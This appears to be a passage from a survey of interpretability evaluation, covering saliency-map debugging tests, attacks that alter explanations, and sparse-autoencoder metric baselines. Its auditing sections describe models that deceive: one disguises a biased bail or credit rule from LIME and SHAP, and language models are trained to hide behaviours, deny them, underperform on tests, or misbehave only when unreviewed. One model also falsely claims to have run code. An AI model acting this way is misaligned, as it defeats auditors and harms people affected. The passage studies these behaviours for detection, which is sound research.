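Other faults are more like everyday mistakes. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in networks' training data and weights, and gave networks unsuitable inputs. For one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then sorted pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and a correct map should mark them.

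Of the 15 methods tested, 13 had a structural similarity (SSIM) of between 0.44 and 0.70 to a map that put all the importance on the background. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Under a more lenient standard, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad, one of the two low scorers, scored highest, at 0.98. But that standard weights the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, so it partly measures how consistent a method's maps are with each other.

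The methods were less useful for other faults. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when the network had learned the right label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). They also gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on digits. Its gradient maps looked similar to those of a network trained on clothes (SSIM 0.70), so someone comparing them by eye could easily miss the fault, even though the two networks' rankings of the pixels were unrelated (correlation 0.001).

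They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw the photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended it. Testers rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps therefore helped least with the model whose predictions looked right, which was where testers most needed them.

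### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when users don't know which fault to look for, unlike the researchers in the background test. They added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray in the youngest group, then trained networks to judge bone age from the X-rays. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the youngest group. In other versions, the false clue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

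On X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps matched the correct map fairly well, with SSIM between 0.65 and 0.81 for the four methods tested. But maps from a sound network that did not use the tag also resembled the correct map, with SSIM between 0.46 and 0.61. A map that marks the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

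An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On these, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and sound networks (SSIM 0.75), so its maps gave little sign of the fault. The other three methods gave maps that differed more, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39. These differences are of limited use, because the engineer has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and noisy maps get low SSIM scores anyway.

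A study with 200 people tested the problem more directly, again using dog breeds and ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers told only some participants about possible false clues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a user-supplied concept, such as stripes, affects a class's score, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

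| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who hadn't been told about false clues rated the faulty model 3 when they had an explanation, one point lower than without one, which suggests doubt rather than rejection. The only group to reject the model had been told about the clues and was using TCAV, which can test only for concepts the user thinks to supply. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, another study from 2022, argues more hopefully that some explanations may detect unknown false clues.

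### Artificial tasks with known rules

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues used faults with a single false clue. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks to follow more complicated rules. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black pictures that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under one rule, the answer is 1 only if both boxes are present, whatever the letter. The researchers tested the networks on every combination of objects to check that they followed each rule.

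They scored a map by the share of its total importance that falls on the relevant objects. If 60% falls on the boxes and 10% on the letter, the map scores 0.6, and any score above 0.5 counts as a pass. Under the two simplest rules, where one object decides the answer, most methods passed on average. Only one, a version of DeepLIFT, passed for every combination of objects under both rules. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the picture, even when the extra objects were irrelevant.

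The methods did much worse under the other five rules, which involved several objects. The only method to pass for every combination under any of these rules was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and it did so only under the two-box rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score fell well below 0.5, even for the simple rules.

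For some of the complicated rules, though, the "correct" map is partly a matter of convention. Under one rule, the network uses the letter only when the large box is absent. The box's absence affects the answer, but a saliency map can't mark a missing object. The results for the simple rules don't have this problem.

### Changing the map but not the answer

So far nobody has been trying to mislead the explanation method. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did so by changing a picture slightly so that the network gives the same answer but the map changes. Write *I*(*x*) for the map of a picture *x*, and *D* for a measure of the difference between two maps. The attack looks for

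$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)$$

The attack works much like PGD, but it is designed to change the saliency map instead of the answer. This requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore calculated the attack's steps on a smoothed version of the network, and the resulting images also changed the original network's maps.

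A network with two input pixels shows why this is possible. Suppose its score is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. For the picture (0.51, 0.50), the gradient map is (1, 0), so only the first pixel matters. Changing each pixel by 0.01 gives (0.50, 0.51), which has the same score but the map (0, 1). Both maps are correct, because the score depends on a different pixel in each picture.

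For networks whose scores curve smoothly, the change in the gradient is approximately *Hδ*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. A purely linear score has no curvature, so the map of the three-pixel classifier from the first section cannot be attacked. To show that many inputs make the problem worse, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a score of the form *g*(*w·x*), where *g* is a curved function. Under the change ε·sign(*w*), the importance of each pixel changes by the fraction

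$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

which grows with the number of pixels when the length of *w* is fixed. But this fraction is the same for every pixel, so the map gets brighter or dimmer without changing its pattern. Changing the pattern takes several units that respond to different pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

In tests on 512 ImageNet photographs, the attack changed the maps far more than random noise did. Random noise of eight brightness levels per pixel alone replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels on average. With changes of the same size, the attack could move the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". The attack also worked on Integrated Gradients, though it was the hardest of the three main methods to attack.

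Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly describes the network's behavior on its picture, so the methods are not broken. But a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy would still have a problem if two scans that look identical gave different maps.

### Hiding a biased rule

Someone who controls the model can mislead its auditors in a different way. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model for bail or credit decisions and has to let a regulator test it. The regulator uses LIME or SHAP, which explain a decision by changing the input and recording how the output changes. LIME makes many altered copies *x′* of a person's record *x*, runs them through the model *f*, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the answers:

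$$\min_g\ \sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x')-g(x')\big]^2+\Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises a complicated *g*. The fitted model's weights are the explanation. SHAP instead replaces some entries in a record with typical values and divides the change in the output among those entries.

Many altered copies look nothing like real records. LIME adds random noise to every entry, which could produce a defendant with 2.37 previous convictions. Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell real records from altered copies and used it to switch between two rules:

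$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the biased rule and ψ is a harmless one that uses an unrelated feature. Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation method mostly receives outputs from the harmless rule.

The experiments used criminal records from Florida, crime figures for American communities, and German credit applications. The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important in 100%, 100% and 91% of cases respectively, and the disguised model's decisions always matched the biased rule. SHAP ranked it first in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases, but disguising the model from SHAP made it noticeably less faithful to the biased rule, with decisions matching in only 91%, 75% and 80% of cases.

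The attack also leaves the discrimination visible in the model's decisions. A regulator who ran real records through the model and compared the outcomes by race would find it without any explanation method. The attack mainly threatens a regulator who relies on explanations instead of that comparison, or who tests the model only on invented records.

### Auditing language models

Researchers now plant behaviours in language models and ask auditors to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and three of four human teams found it. In an exercise that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

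Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

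| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

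With automatic prompts, a second language model writes a varied set of inputs and runs them all. Without automatic prompts, the first three tools were no better than chat alone. The agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Honesty steering made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, so the agent followed false leads. As in the studies with people, a tool that produces good evidence doesn't help much if its user ignores or misreads it.

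Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped with some models. The agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times. The agent was allowed a generous ten guesses per investigation, with no penalty for wrong ones, so these rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

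### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* warned in 2021 that results from such tests might not carry over to real use. One reason is that planted faults may be too easy to find. Casper and colleagues raise this objection to their own benchmark because networks tend to learn a very strong link between a trojan's trigger and its label.

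Their results suggest that how well a trigger suits the tool matters more than how strongly the network responds to it. The object triggers had the weakest effect on the network, yet the three best tools revealed them 71 to 80% of the time. These tools use real photographs or an image generator, so their output tends to look like objects. Tools may fail on style triggers partly because those triggers are so odd, such as a photograph redrawn in jellybeans, and these failures are weak evidence of how the tools would handle everyday faults.

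Casper and colleagues also tested SNAFUE on natural faults in an ordinary ResNet-18. Earlier researchers had found nine cases in which pasting one natural image into another made an ImageNet network give a particular wrong answer. SNAFUE found images that caused the wrong answer in all nine cases without human help, and most resembled the ones already known. This shows that a tool can succeed on both planted and natural faults, though people had already found these natural ones.

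The language-model results support the objection more strongly. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour using documents that described it, and discouraged confessions with the weaker of their two methods, the agent found the behaviour 51.3% of the time on average across tools. When they used example conversations and the stronger method, it found the behaviour 22.2% of the time. The best tool, raw text continuation, found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first, easier group, perhaps because it leads a model to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. A high score may therefore depend on traces of the planting that a natural fault would not leave. Failure on an easy planted fault is more informative, because a tool that misses it is unlikely to find a subtler one.

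In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested one method on both kinds of behaviour. They trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies. For example, one stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks exposed the misbehaviour no more often in these models than in harmless control models.

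The researchers then trained a small, random share of each model's adjustable weights on open examples of the misbehaviour. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it from fewer weights. With 5% of the weights trained, all five models showed it more strongly than their controls. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the model they were built from, even though the examples only roughly matched the hidden behaviours.

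Kane and colleagues tested a naturally occurring fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training the whole add-on. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The method can test only for behaviours that an auditor already suspects and can illustrate with examples. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

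## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The auditing agent in AuditBench had a sparse autoencoder (SAE) among its tools. SAEs are widely used to look inside language models, but nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested those scores with random baselines. Some randomised the language model and others randomised part of the SAE. Several of the scores hardly fell.

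### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by an activation, a list of numbers. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. An SAE tries to undo the packing. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds *x* from it:

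$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

The entries of *z* are the latents. The encoder (the first equation) decides which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder (the second) gives each latent a fixed direction $d_j$ and adds up the directions of the active ones. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

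where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many latents.

Take an activation with two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, at a penalty of 2.8λ. Twice the third direction also rebuilds it exactly, at a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the reconstruction with one active latent.

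Newer designs limit the active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In all of them, researchers hope that each direction will match one thing the model represents, such as legal language, though nothing in the loss requires this.

### What the scores measure

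The oldest score is explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A score of 0.85 means that the squared error is 15% of what it would be if the SAE always returned the average activation.

Automatic labelling tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. A second model sees the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second model's accuracy, and guessing would get 0.5.

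Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. The tester finds the latent whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has concentrated the concept in a single latent. Testers also repeat the test with the five latents that differ most.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's behaviour. In the RAVEL test, the tester replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages how often the edit changes the chosen fact and how often it leaves the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

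SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, includes versions of all four.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation test for saliency maps to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the real model and on three random versions of it. The first was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

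They also needed a case with nothing consistent to find. For this noise control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, so the model would receive a different input for the word "papers" each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored the labels for 100 latents from each SAE by marking tokens in a passage and asking a language model whether the marks fitted the latent's description. For the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models. The labelling scores separated trained from random models better in the smallest Pythia, where random models scored relatively low.

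The noise control shows that the labelling score isn't high for just any input. It seems to depend heavily on whether each token has a consistent representation, and a random network provides that. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $x=\sum_j a_j f_j$. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx=\sum_j a_j\,(Wf_j)$$

The result has new directions with the same coefficients, so it is exactly as sparse as before. This resembles the earlier finding that probes could read sentiment from a random BERT. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small experiments by Heap and colleagues. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full language model.

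Heap and colleagues also trained a very crude SAE on the Pythia model with a billion weights. It had only twice as many latents as input dimensions, with four active at a time. It explained clearly less variance than usual, but its labelling scores were about the same.

### One token or many

Heap and colleagues expected random models to yield simpler latents, and they found a measure that showed this. For each latent they took the passages that activated it most and worked out the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token *t*. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

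$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to scattered tokens with nothing in common, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate quality. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to a variety of tokens and still got a good label.

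In layer 8 of the largest trained model, one latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. By contrast, a latent from a random model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark, the comic-book hero. Its automatic label incorrectly described it as responding to people or entities with authority over something, so even a single-token latent could get a poor label.

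Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary. Entropy is a flawed measure of abstraction, because a latent that fires on both "the" and "The" has higher entropy than one that fires only on "the" without being more abstract. But entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones, which the labelling score failed to do.

### A test with known directions

Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026, since revised) began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. To match the data, they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 could be active. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

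When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which are trained at several sizes at once) reached an explained variance of about 0.67, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK was an exception, recovering 99.9% of them.

Real features vary greatly in how often they occur, so the researchers repeated the test with some features thousands of times more common than others. Explained variance was about 0.71. TopK now recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong directions.

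Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit for each token leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also argue that its advantage is an artefact of the simple set-up, because on real activations TopK scored no further above its random baselines than other designs did. But the paper's main argument is that these scores don't show whether directions are correct, and if so, they can't show that TopK's advantage is an artefact. On a more realistic synthetic test with related features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average best cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others at the same sparsity setting.

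### Freezing part of the SAE

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues kept the model as it was and randomised part of the SAE. This is a different test from that of Heap and colleagues, because the activations still contain everything the model has learned. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
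- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine which contexts excite each latent, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that start random and may change in training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

The table gives average scores over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

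| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the one for causal editing from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. The soft-frozen decoder was the strongest overall and also came close on labelling (0.88 against 0.90).

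The fully frozen baselines did much worse at reconstructing activations. With JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.58 for the frozen decoder and about 0.6 for the frozen encoder, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.554 was only slightly above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, every SAE, including the trained ones, had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones there.

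Across all three layers, trained SAEs significantly beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. Many of the remaining gaps may be real but too small to detect with three runs each. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match trained SAEs, though the gaps are smaller than we would expect if these scores mainly measured how well the SAE had learned its directions.

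### What a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

The soft-frozen decoder sounds nearly random, but it can learn a good deal. Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction, with length 1. At the limit, the final direction is

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction of length 1 at right angles to *r*. The squared length of *d* is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so training may choose 36% of it freely. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent that puts its whole allowance towards one feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, almost 30 times the typical chance value.

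Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within the reach of any of their 73,728 latents is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. So a soft-frozen latent is extremely unlikely to match a chosen feature exactly, but it could still match it partially, which may be enough for good scores.

The paper's table also includes results with tighter limits, such as a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start. Comparing these results shows how much it helps to let the decoder change slightly during training.

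| Lowest cosine allowed | Share free to be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Freeing a tenth of each decoder direction's squared length closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and trained directions, and three quarters of the gap in editing. Learned directions therefore matter for both scores, but a small learned part gives most of the benefit. Probing with one latent doesn't show this pattern, and the frozen decoder scores higher on it than the soft-frozen ones.

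(The frozen decoder in the earlier table scored 0.570 instead of 0.430 because the researchers drew its directions to follow the overall spread of real activations. That baseline is random but not ignorant of the model.)

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they noticed that SAEs make most of their progress early, while their directions are still close to where they started. One JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 at the end. They suspect that SAEs succeed mainly through small adjustments to random directions. But directions that are free to move may end up far from where they started. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, reports a median cosine of 0.231 between initial and final directions, which leaves about 5% of the squared length along the original direction.

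### Scores that ignore the decoder

One reason probing and labelling barely respond to frozen directions is that they don't use the directions. Both tests depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder so that every latent had some other latent's direction. The probing score with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the labelling score stayed at 0.790. The causal editing score, which does depend on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

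With the decoder frozen, the encoder could still learn which tokens should activate each latent, and the language model was a trained one, so it isn't surprising that the latents had sensible labels. Freezing the encoder is a better test of the probing and labelling scores. It lowered the probing score more than freezing the decoder did, and only about 30% of the latents had a labelling score above 0.7.

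Chanin also tested an untrained SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active latents. It did worse than the trained SAE on all six tests Chanin examined, scoring 0.744 in probing and 0.694 in labelling, so the tests can detect complete randomness. But without this baseline, a probing score of 0.744 could be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

### How much the scores vary by chance

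Chanin's main subject was whether SAEBench can tell a better SAE from a worse one. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE, varying only the random seed, which controls choices such as the examples used. If the scores have a standard deviation *s*, two single runs must differ by

$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\,\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

before a tester can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and *t* allows for having estimated *s* from only five runs.

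| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

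The gap of 0.029 between the frozen decoder (0.692) and the trained SAE (0.721) is below the 0.035 needed to distinguish single runs when probing with one latent. That threshold comes from a different SAE, and Chanin's measurements on three others imply thresholds of 0.012 to 0.024, which the gap exceeds. Korznikov and colleagues also averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but their test found no significant difference for this pair. The result is best read as inconclusive, and it is only weak evidence that the frozen decoder is as good as the trained one, because a noisy test would often miss a gap of this size.

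Probing with five latents is much less noisy than with one, and the same two SAEs scored 0.797 and 0.849. That gap, which the one-latent scores alone would not have shown, is more than four times the smallest reliable difference for single runs.

Two of the tests have worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then checks whether deleting the latents linked to gender removes the confusion. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession, then checks whether the classifiers for other professions still work. Chanin trained four SAEs and tested them at 28 points during training. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. With the standard ten latents, the spurious correlation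 removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin also checked two tests of SAEs on artificial data with known features. An ideal SAE, built from the true directions and activations, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. However, scores on both fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder, a change that labelling and probing did not detect. A replacement would need to detect it too.

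The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Even this test did poorly on the comparisons that SAE designers usually make. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other measures, the best-scoring design changed with the random seed.

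### Are the SAEs or the metrics at fault?

The random baselines mostly expose a fault in the metrics. Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from real models, and they changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one about the metrics' shortcomings. Korznikov and colleagues describe their revised paper as a criticism of evaluation methods.

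Defenders of SAEs had made much the same point when the first version appeared. In an online thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, one commenter argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest kind to label, so a random model full of them will score well. The commenter added that random baselines weren't new. Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents, but its researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. The entropy results of Heap and colleagues support this defence. But the defence also implies that the average labelling score, which researchers had used as evidence of learned features, can be high when there are none.

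Tests with clearer right answers do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues with models trained on records of chess games, where the board position is known. Reconstructing the board from an SAE's latents scored 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one.

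Other comparisons support the same conclusion, with more reservations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that SAEs on a random GPT-2 get high labelling scores, but their features did not reappear when the SAEs were retrained from other starting points. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly an SAE's directions cover the space of activations. Coverage was more uneven for a trained model than for its random copy at all ten layers compared, though this was only one pair of models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained SAE matched biomedical terms clearly better than a random dictionary of the same width and average sparsity. The random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations, and it was also a slightly weak baseline because 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used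 to set it up.

Noël compared a trained SAE with a soft-frozen one by switching off single latents and measuring the change in the model's predictions. The trained SAE's latents had 1.19 times the effect of the soft-frozen SAE's, although the result depended on how tightly the baseline was frozen. Such measurements can mislead because researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it is most active. In Noël's experiments, that token was the same in two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents, and much of the apparent disagreement between SAEs came from measuring them at different tokens.

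Some of the evidence against SAEs still holds because it doesn't depend on the disputed metrics. In the synthetic test, three of four designs missed nearly all the true directions even with ideal settings. On the chess models, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs had lost information that the model contained. Chanin cites a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case with limited training. Reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5% of that expected from random directions.

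Better reconstruction can come with less dependable features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded passages without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. When they raised the number of active latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after the rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare latents tend to barely make the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them out.
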